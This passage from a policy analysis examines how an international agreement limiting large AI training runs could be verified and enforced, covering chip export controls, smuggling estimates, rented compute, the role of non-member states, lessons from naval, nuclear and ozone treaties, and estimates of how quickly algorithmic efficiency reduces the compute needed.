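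A middle course would be to start with the verification that exposes the least and leave room for more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to fill its gaps quickly once governments are willing. Verification under the nuclear deal between Iran and several other powers was also incomplete. Coe and Vaynman note that the deal allowed extensive monitoring of civilian nuclear sites but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think incomplete transparency can be enough to support a deal, and that demanding full access might have prevented one.

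The United States and China could begin with chip counts at purely commercial data centres and test more sensitive checks together. As a precedent for joint testing, Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Governments later used their work in a treaty, but Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Ansari cites estimates that most AI chips will not contain secure counters for another five and a half to eight years. Until then, an agreement that checked individual training runs would have to rely largely on company records and human inspectors, the methods most likely to expose other secrets.

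## What states outside the deep regime can do

If the United States and China opened their data centres to each other, other countries would still have about 18% of the world's AI compute and most of the factories that make more. Without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up, likely in a couple of years. If the United States paused alone, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in around six months. They cite data comparing models from different countries, and add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. The delay could be longer if suppliers refused to sell the next developer any chips.

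Premise 4 of the argument from concentration is that light duties or a denial of chips can keep all states outside the deep regime from completing a dangerous project.

### Suppliers, hosts and potential developers

What an agreement would need from a country depends on the country's role in AI.

| Role | Examples | Minimum duty | Who would notice it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | Records of all AI chips, memory and lithography machines sold, with some checks at the plants | A few manufacturers |
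| Host | Malaysia, Singapore | Customs checks, a register of chips, and reports from cloud companies on large foreign customers | Importers, data centres and their customers |
| Potential developer | Japan, South Korea, France | Reports of large training runs, and inspection of any cluster big enough for one | AI developers, and perhaps the armed forces |

For suppliers, the earlier MIRI draft on the website If Anyone Builds It suggests monitoring memory production, the fabrication of the main processors and every later step up to server assembly. Inspectors could ignore phone chips, because AI chips are recognisable by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Chipmakers already do some of this checking. Under US rules, a factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer the US government has not approved must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip.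 A rule that took effect in November 2026 left fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Keeping production records would therefore be a much smaller change for TSMC than admitting Chinese inspectors to its factories.

Malaysia shows what a host might do. In March 2025, its trade minister said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune (2025)). Malaysia then began requiring permits to export advanced American chips or move them through the country (The Decoder, *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*). In October 2026, it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*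 (2026)). At the 2025 price used earlier, that sum would buy about 390 H100s, more than the 290 that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

These duties are light in that nobody has to look inside a data centre, but they strongly affect whether controls work. This is why Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, calls Malaysia a "compute neutral" whose choices will decide whether American export controls work.

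Light duties are less suitable for states that could become developers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites government figures showing that South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, each with the computing power of several H100s. The cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in well under 100 days, so inspectors enforcing an agreement with that limit would have to check it about as closely as an American cluster. The rest of Japan might need only light monitoring, so it would make more sense to apply deep inspection to large sites than to whole countries.

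This works only if the threshold is high. MIRI's draft would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which MIRI notes is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Under that limit, universities in dozens of countries would face close inspection.

### Renting chips in another country

Customs checks do not cover rented compute, because the chips stay where they are. A developer can send its data and code to a data centre abroad, train a model there and download the weights. In 2025 Malaysia's government said it was looking into a report that engineers from a Chinese company had flown in to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and planned to take the models home (Fortune (2025)). At the time, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out rented compute, so they understate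 how much computing Chinese companies could use.

The United States has since restricted the practice. In November 2026 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is

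12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 39 days for one of 10^24. A treaty aimed at the largest training runs could adopt a similar limit, but a treaty with MIRI's threshold would need a much lower limit.

To apply such a rule, a cloud company has to know who its large customers are and who owns them, but it does not have to examine their work. This is much less intrusive than letting a rival's inspectors see the training code. It also provides less information, because a customer's name and order size do not show whether the customer is training a model or running one.

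The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Singapore said it was studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A few days before the announcement, when Malaysia was already expecting new controls, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for its upcoming data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Malaysia was also considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips (iNews24, 2026). Even rules that expose few secrets can therefore be expensive for a host, which might refuse an agreement because of the lost investment rather than the inspections.

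An agreement could give hosts better terms. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would let non-parties rent chips in member states, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. However, it mentions a ban on such rentals as a further step. Renting also gives members more control than selling, since they can disconnect a customer at any time but cannot easily recover a chip they have sold.

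### How well chip controls have worked

The best evidence on whether chips can be kept from an outsider comes from American controls on China. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate channels. Epoch AI lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each is thought to sell.

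| Estimate of smuggling into China through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From reported diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's resale method both draw on the same earlier study. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the reported diversions, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court. The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same reported cases would imply eight times as much smuggling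 at 10% as at 80%.

Trade records provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports, a gap that could reflect smuggling. In the largest American indictment, $2.5 billion of servers contained roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. But not every server contains AI chips, and countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records, and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

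Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider would need 29,000, or 6% of that amount, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It would need 0.06% to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

A smaller country would probably find smuggling much harder than China has. China has many rich companies that want chips, and reselling controlled chips is legal there. Under a joint agreement, China would help enforce the controls, and officials would track new chips from the factory. China's experience is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a country such as Iran could get, but it suggests that controls are better at reducing the number of chips than at keeping it below a few hundred.

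### Problems that non-parties create

MIRI has published a list of ways countries outside its proposed agreement could weaken it, with replies. For example, a member could secretly move research to a non-party. MIRI would extend the ban to members' people and companies abroad, so that they could not legally fund, teach or host the research anywhere. Members would also share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. The legal ban should deter private companies, but it would do less against a government that backed the project, since that government would not prosecute its own researchers. Other members would have to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to detect it.

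Researchers might also leave on their own. Because few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful could help a non-party considerably. MIRI would discourage them from travelling to such countries, threaten them with arrest and pay them to do safer research instead. However, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If their home countries stayed out, many could join a project there by going home, and the United States or China would find it hard to treat them as fugitives.

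Companies in countries outside the agreement could undercut competitors that pay for compliance, which would give companies everywhere a reason to lobby against joining. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from these countries. If the United States and China both enforced the ban, companies in those countries would lose access to two of the world's largest markets. The ban would also hurt customers in member states, who would lose access to cheaper or better services.

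Members also have to monitor every non-party, even those that never attempt anything dangerous. MIRI points out that this is most expensive early on, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the work, and that the cost could deter small countries from joining. It expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the early monitoring. A treaty with two members therefore avoids a lot of negotiation but still requires nearly as much surveillance as a broader one.

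### Denying chips and using force

MIRI argues that many of these problems disappear if non-parties have no chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control every difficult step in chipmaking, and the chips that non-parties already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

Waiting for a country's existing chips to fail could take a long time. Suppose a country stays outside with 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of all those sold by the end of 2025, and half of its remaining chips fail every three years. Its stock would take more than eight years to fall below the 29,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and about 28 years to fall below the 290 needed for 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years, so waiting for chips to fail would not be enough. Obsolescence would not help much either, since an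 old chip can perform as many operations as it did when new. This is why MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

If persuasion fails, MIRI's draft allows members to respond with trade restrictions, visa bans and sanctions, and then with cyberattacks or narrowly targeted military strikes on the facilities involved. Members could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous activity ended.

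Such threats would be more credible against some countries than others. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in any of them could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI also acknowledges that members may not be sure they can stop an outsider's project. Members with their own chips may then abandon the agreement and join the race.

Coercion can let a strict agreement survive with few members, but it has costs of its own. Suppose that admitting a country on light terms costs the existing members B in benefits and I in inspections. Leaving it out costs them S in surveillance, and there is a probability p that they will have to act against it, at a cost of E. Admitting the country is cheaper as long as

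B + I < S + p × E.

Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a country with few chips needs little surveillance and is very unlikely to attempt a violation. Leaving it out of the agreement adds almost no expense or risk, so compute concentration eases the tradeoff between depth and breadth. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a few hundred chips are enough for a violation, so dozens of countries need more surveillance and are more likely to attempt one. Members can still keep strict terms and leave some countries out, but they would then spend on surveillance and enforcement what they had saved on negotiation.

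### Whether mid-sized states could build their own

Some states might prefer to develop frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would pool chips, researchers and data. Sharing makes sense because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. Mid-sized economies are far behind the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. (These counts miss many chips in every country.) They also expect that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion.

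The hope was that five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, would be ready by 2027, but the European Commission did not open the tender until July 2026, according to Brookings. The Commission offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. Five American companies may spend over $700 billion on data centres and other capital investments in 2026 alone. Brookings concludes that no coalition of mid-sized states can match this spending, and recommends that they concentrate on areas such as robotics and industrial AI.

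Abecassis and colleagues accept that the group could not match American spending in the short term, but think it could get close to the frontier through better methods and a narrower focus. Even if it never got close, the group could break a treaty with a fixed limit. The 79,000 H100-equivalents could support two runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and 500,000 chips no better than an H100 could support 17.

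Pooling could also make verification easier. A joint project would probably use a few large sites and involve staff from many governments, so it would be harder to hide than a national project. The partners might accept close inspection in return for a share in running the agreement. They would have some bargaining power because the leaders depend on European lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. But Noetra, like most such projects, relies on Nvidia chips, so the United States could cut off its supply.

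### The complaint about rules made by two powers

Governments that could join on light terms may object to having little say in setting them. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China initially make up the whole executive council, which decides unanimously. Any member state's training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A university in Brazil might therefore need permission from two foreign powers to train a medium-sized model, even though Brazil had no vote on the limit. If one member attacked a data centre, the council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The ban on larger runs would also leave the two powers with the best existing models.

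MIRI defends the small council partly on the grounds that it can change the rules quickly. Members outside the council could request short-notice inspections and send representatives to the body that decides which research to restrict. But the council would have to approve each inspection, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state without its own frontier AI must either rely on foreign systems, which their owners can restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. In June 2026, an American directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Brookings reports that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that had given up its own project in return for access to those models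 would have had neither during the suspension.

The two powers are also building rival groups. Pax Silica, led by the United States, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to models, and has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent it. Brookings notes that the wording could also cover cooperation among mid-sized states unrelated to China.

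Pax Silica brings together several suppliers an agreement would need, but it was set up to strengthen one side of the rivalry. Its members would have to agree to use the same supply chain to enforce limits on the United States as well as China. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes it as a "coalition of capabilities" based on trading economic benefits rather than on shared values.

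Chatham House finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure than about regulating AI, and that mid-sized powers no longer want strict rules because they fear being left behind. Offering these countries compute in return for customs checks and chip registers may therefore make wide membership easier to achieve. The treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer made similar exchanges. The environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied also attracted far more members when they offered help to developing countries, though the study may overstate the effect.

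The leaders could provide the benefits without giving up much. MIRI suggests offering access to the members' computing clusters, technical assistance and help with the costs of monitoring. Based on the figures used earlier, 1% of the compute in the United States at the end of 2025 would have been about 144,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Abecassis and colleagues counted in the rest of the G7.

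However, computing time in an American data centre, the cheapest benefit to provide, is also the easiest to withdraw, and a country can lose it overnight. Chips installed on the country's own territory would be harder to take away, but it could use them to break the agreement, so inspectors would need regular access. Countries that want only to use AI may accept rented time, especially if several members guarantee it. Those that want to build their own models, such as South Korea and France, would probably ask for the chips and a vote.

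## Earlier agreements among the few holders of a technology

Rivals have tried before to control a technology while only a few of them had it. Four well-known attempts are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, both of 1987. The AI proposals would mostly impose lasting, intrusive inspection on the main holders and light duties on everyone else. None of the four treaties achieved that combination, though the INF Treaty came close for 13 years.

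| Treaty | Holders | Verification | Outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Five naval powers | Exchange of data on new ships, no inspections | Germany built ships that prompted France to build more | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later |
| NPT, 1968 | Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | International inspections, mainly in states without weapons | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined | Still in force, with about 190 parties |
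| INF, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Intrusive inspections of each other until 2001 | China built many missiles of the banned ranges | The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal, 1987 | A few producers, mostly American and European | National reports, plus measurements of the air | China and India held out for aid, then joined | Still in force, with every UN member |

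### Warships

The Washington conference took less than three months. The United States had the largest building programme and made the largest offer. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), it proposed to give up 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons if Britain gave up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. It eventually gave up 771,000 tons.

The treaty capped each power's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). On the index used earlier for compute, that is as concentrated as if 4.1 equal powers had all the tonnage. AI compute is more concentrated, at 1.9.

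To verify the limits, each power had to tell the others the weight, dimensions and building dates of its new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but the text has no provision for inspections. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, but their weight was easier to understate. Naval Gazing (2018), a history blog and so a weaker source, describes extensive cheating on tonnage and considers Japan's Mogami cruisers probably the worst case. Japan also designed these cruisers so that they could later take bigger guns, which it installed after leaving the treaties.

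The powers could build smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to eight inches. The U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies responded by building cruisers close to the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers too. Japan then built up to its limit in each category and invested in what the treaties did not cover, including land-based naval aircraft.

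A cap on AI training runs could shift competition in a similar way. Ansari points out that developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time per question, which a training cap would not restrict.

The treaty also had a form of export control. A member's shipyards could not build an outsider a warship larger than the treaty allowed members themselves, and no member could transfer its own warships to a foreign navy. These rules did not restrict outsiders with their own shipyards. According to the U.S. Navy, the organisers had left Germany out because they believed the Treaty of Versailles had already settled its disarmament. In 1929 Germany began building a small but heavily armed battleship. France responded with larger ones, and Italy then responded to France's.

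Japan ended the arrangement. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one, and many of its naval officers wanted equality. As compensation, the United States and Britain had agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, but this did not satisfy the critics for long. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* says Japan refused to extend the treaties because it resented its second-class status. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936, with a clause that allowed them larger guns if Japan stayed out. They soon used the clause, so Japan's departure loosened the limits on the remaining holders.

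### Missiles

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for deep verification between two rivals. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases and watched their destruction. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five.

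Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The inspectors checked vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not have to watch the work inside. An AI agreement could use a similar method at chip-packaging plants, where inspectors could count finished chips without learning how the manufacturer makes them.

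The treaty also gave other states limited duties. Five West European countries with American missiles on their territory agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to the relevant sites, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia admitted American inspectors. None of the seven had to open its own armed forces to inspection. A country that hosts foreign data centres might accept similar terms.

However, the missiles were only a small part of each side's nuclear arsenal, so giving them up did not greatly weaken either side's defences. The ban was also total, so finding a single missile after the deadline would have proved a violation. Finding an AI chip would prove much less, because both sides would keep millions of chips for lawful work.

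The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials say Russia developed the missile after the inspections stopped. The inspections might not have found it, because they covered only declared sites, but the timing suggests that verification should last as long as the ban.

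China was the other reason the Trump administration gave for leaving the treaty. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. The United States and Russia had invited other countries to accept the same ban in 2007, but offered them little in return, and none joined. The treaty's two parties had most of the world's missiles of this kind when it began but no longer did thirty years later, and the treaty had no means of adjusting to the change.

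### Nuclear weapons and their suppliers

SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a balance between commitments to disarm, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to share peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

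The inspections therefore fall mainly on states without the weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily open some civilian sites to inspectors, but the treaty does not require them to open their arsenals. The AI proposals would instead subject the biggest holders to the closest inspection. The NPT's large membership shows that many states will accept inspection of a technology they do not have, in return for access to its civilian uses and some assurance about their neighbours. It is little evidence that the holders will accept inspection themselves.

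Many governments resent the unequal terms. Belfield expects similar complaints about an agreement on chips, especially from large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

The inspections also developed slowly. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding. Those terms concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq, an NPT member, built a secret programme elsewhere. *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, from an American national laboratory, recounts that the programme's discovery in 1991 also exposed a gap in export controls. Iraq had imported equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, which suppliers had hardly controlled. The IAEA adopted stronger inspection terms only in 1997, 40 years after its founding.

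Suppliers began to organise soon after the NPT took effect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates the first committee on exports to 1971 and its own creation to 1975. The main impetus for creating the group was India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union were founding members. Their cooperation is probably the best precedent for a joint American and Chinese effort to keep chips from others, because they restricted sales to third countries while still building weapons against each other.

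But the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. France refused to make sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, and the other suppliers could not resolve the dispute. Britain had learned by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled equipment for its nuclear programme. Without a working forum, Britain took several years to arrange controls with other suppliers, and Pakistan eventually built a bomb.

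The group now has 48 participating governments, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Its guidelines are voluntary. A buyer of equipment for enriching uranium must meet extra conditions, such as accepting the IAEA's stronger inspections. For goods that also have non-nuclear uses, governments only assess the risk of misuse. The group can also make exceptions for political reasons, as it did for India in 2008 at America's urging. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out stricter rules for AI, under which governments would track every new chip from the factory and normally refuse all transfers to countries outside the agreement.

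### Why fewer makers should help

Belfield argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The nuclear figures come from a 2019 textbook on safeguards, which Sastry and colleagues also cite.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each manufacturer of a product has a 5% chance of selling it to a forbidden buyer, independently of the others. With n manufacturers, the chance that at least one does so is

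1 − 0.95^n.

| Manufacturers | Chance that at least one sells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 59 | 95% |

The 5% figure is invented, and real companies' decisions are not independent because they respond to the same prices and laws. But the example shows that a buyer with 59 possible sellers needs only one lax company or government.

Some steps in the chip supply chain are less concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, calculates the concentration index for several steps. Advanced packaging is about as concentrated as if 1.2 equal-sized firms shared the whole market, high-bandwidth memory as if 2.4 did, and chip-design software as if nearly five did. Five firms together make 90% of silicon wafers, and five make 70% of the equipment used in chip factories.

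The comparison is less reassuring for finished chips, because smugglers do not have to buy them from the manufacturer. Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, even though very few companies make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Nuclear suppliers organised only after India's test, and tightened their rules only after Iraq's programme came to light. A similar delay with AI chips would mean that more of them had already been sold and were therefore harder to track.

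### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest example of a treaty that became broader and deeper at the same time. It first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and related chemicals called halons. A few companies in rich countries made most of the CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. The protocol could take effect once 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a small group of large consumers could start without waiting for everyone else.

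Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. Developing countries with low consumption received ten more years to comply.

China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol, because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

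Meanwhile, the limits became stricter. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it, whereas in the World Trade Organization a single member can block a decision.

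Verification was fairly light, since governments mostly reported their own production and trade. But CFCs remain in the air for decades, so scientists can estimate total emissions without entering any factory. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

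Agreeing was also easier for the main producers because they expected to sell the substitutes. An AI agreement would require the main holders of the technology to give up something for which they have no substitute.

### What the four cases support

Four chosen cases can suggest explanations but cannot test them. *Factors Affecting Arms Control*, a study of the treaties between the world wars, calls drawing conclusions from even that one period "a hazardous undertaking". Looking only at signed treaties also leaves out attempts that failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so even complete concentration did not produce an agreement.

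Both of the treaties that ended lost a major holder: Japan left one because it would no longer accept a lower limit, and the United States left the other because it believed Russia was cheating. Outsiders added to the pressure. An AI agreement could provoke a grievance like Japan's. If it stopped both sides from adding chips, it would fix America's compute at about seven times China's, whereas the naval treaty allowed the United States only 1.7 times as much tonnage as Japan. Capping training runs at the same size for both countries would be easier to defend as equal.

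The two treaties that gained many members restricted trade and offered a benefit for joining. Under the NPT, the benefit was access to civilian nuclear technology, and under the Montreal Protocol it was money and extra time to comply. The INF Treaty had nothing comparable to offer China. These cases support giving outsiders computing time or other help, but they do not show how much would be enough.

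The cases provide less evidence on whether a small agreement should come first. None of the four followed the path that most AI proposals recommend, in which a broad treaty grows out of a deep agreement between two rivals. Ansari proposes moving from domestic rules to agreements between two states and then to a multilateral treaty, and argues that nuclear governance developed in this order, but the NPT opened for signature in 1968, four years before the superpowers first agreed to limit their own nuclear missiles. The Montreal Protocol was open to all countries from the start.

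### How AI chips differ

Civilian companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the battleships and missiles. Inspections would therefore threaten commercial secrets as well as military ones, and the companies could lobby against them. Belfield recalls that American drug companies did so in the 1990s, when governments were negotiating inspections for the treaty banning biological weapons. Those negotiations failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

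Chips are also harder to detect than the other technologies. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the instruments they use for nuclear material. Unlike CFCs, chips leave no trace in the air, and they are far easier to hide than battleships. A large data centre is much more visible, but a smuggler can move the chips before anyone installs them.

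Stolen information is also more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues argue that the design of a nuclear weapon is often not enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material and the skills. Someone who obtains a stolen or published AI model can use it without having to train it.

AI chips also go out of date much faster than battleships did. Under the naval treaty, a country normally couldn't replace a battleship until the ship was 20 years old, so a navy cut off from foreign shipyards could have kept a useful fleet for a long time. Cutting off its supply of new chips would hurt an AI company sooner, though the company could still use its old chips to exceed a fixed limit.

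The largest difference may be that the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. For decades, the IAEA has planned its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors of AI would have no such stable quantity, because a number of chips that is harmless when governments sign an agreement could be enough for a dangerous project a few years later.

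## Whether better algorithms will put dangerous training within reach of more states

The argument from concentration assumes that dangerous AI takes a very large amount of compute (premise 1) and will continue to for long enough to matter (premise 5). Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, but researchers have estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. On most of their estimates, a project that needs 29,000 H100s today would need about 1,000 within one and a half to five years.

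### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency covers the whole recipe for training a model, including the design of the network, the method of adjusting its weights and usually the choice of data. A better recipe reaches the same performance with fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C0 now will take

C(t) = C0 / r^t

after t years. With r = 3, for example, a run of 10^26 FLOP shrinks to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

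The simplest way to estimate r is to pick a test score, find models that reached it at different dates, and compare their training compute. Few models have both a known training size and comparable scores, so a single pair can distort the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of two similar models released about a month apart, the later one using a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies an improvement of more than 200 million times a year.

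The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8.

Such tests soon become too easy to show progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assume that

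capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models and that k averaged 0.168, which gives

r = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is k, which could be estimated only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Used alone, one family would give an r of 4, another 5 and the third 20.

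Other researchers have measured slightly different things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers match a capability that others have already reached. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to run a model at a given level, supplemented by estimates for training.

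| Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | – |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

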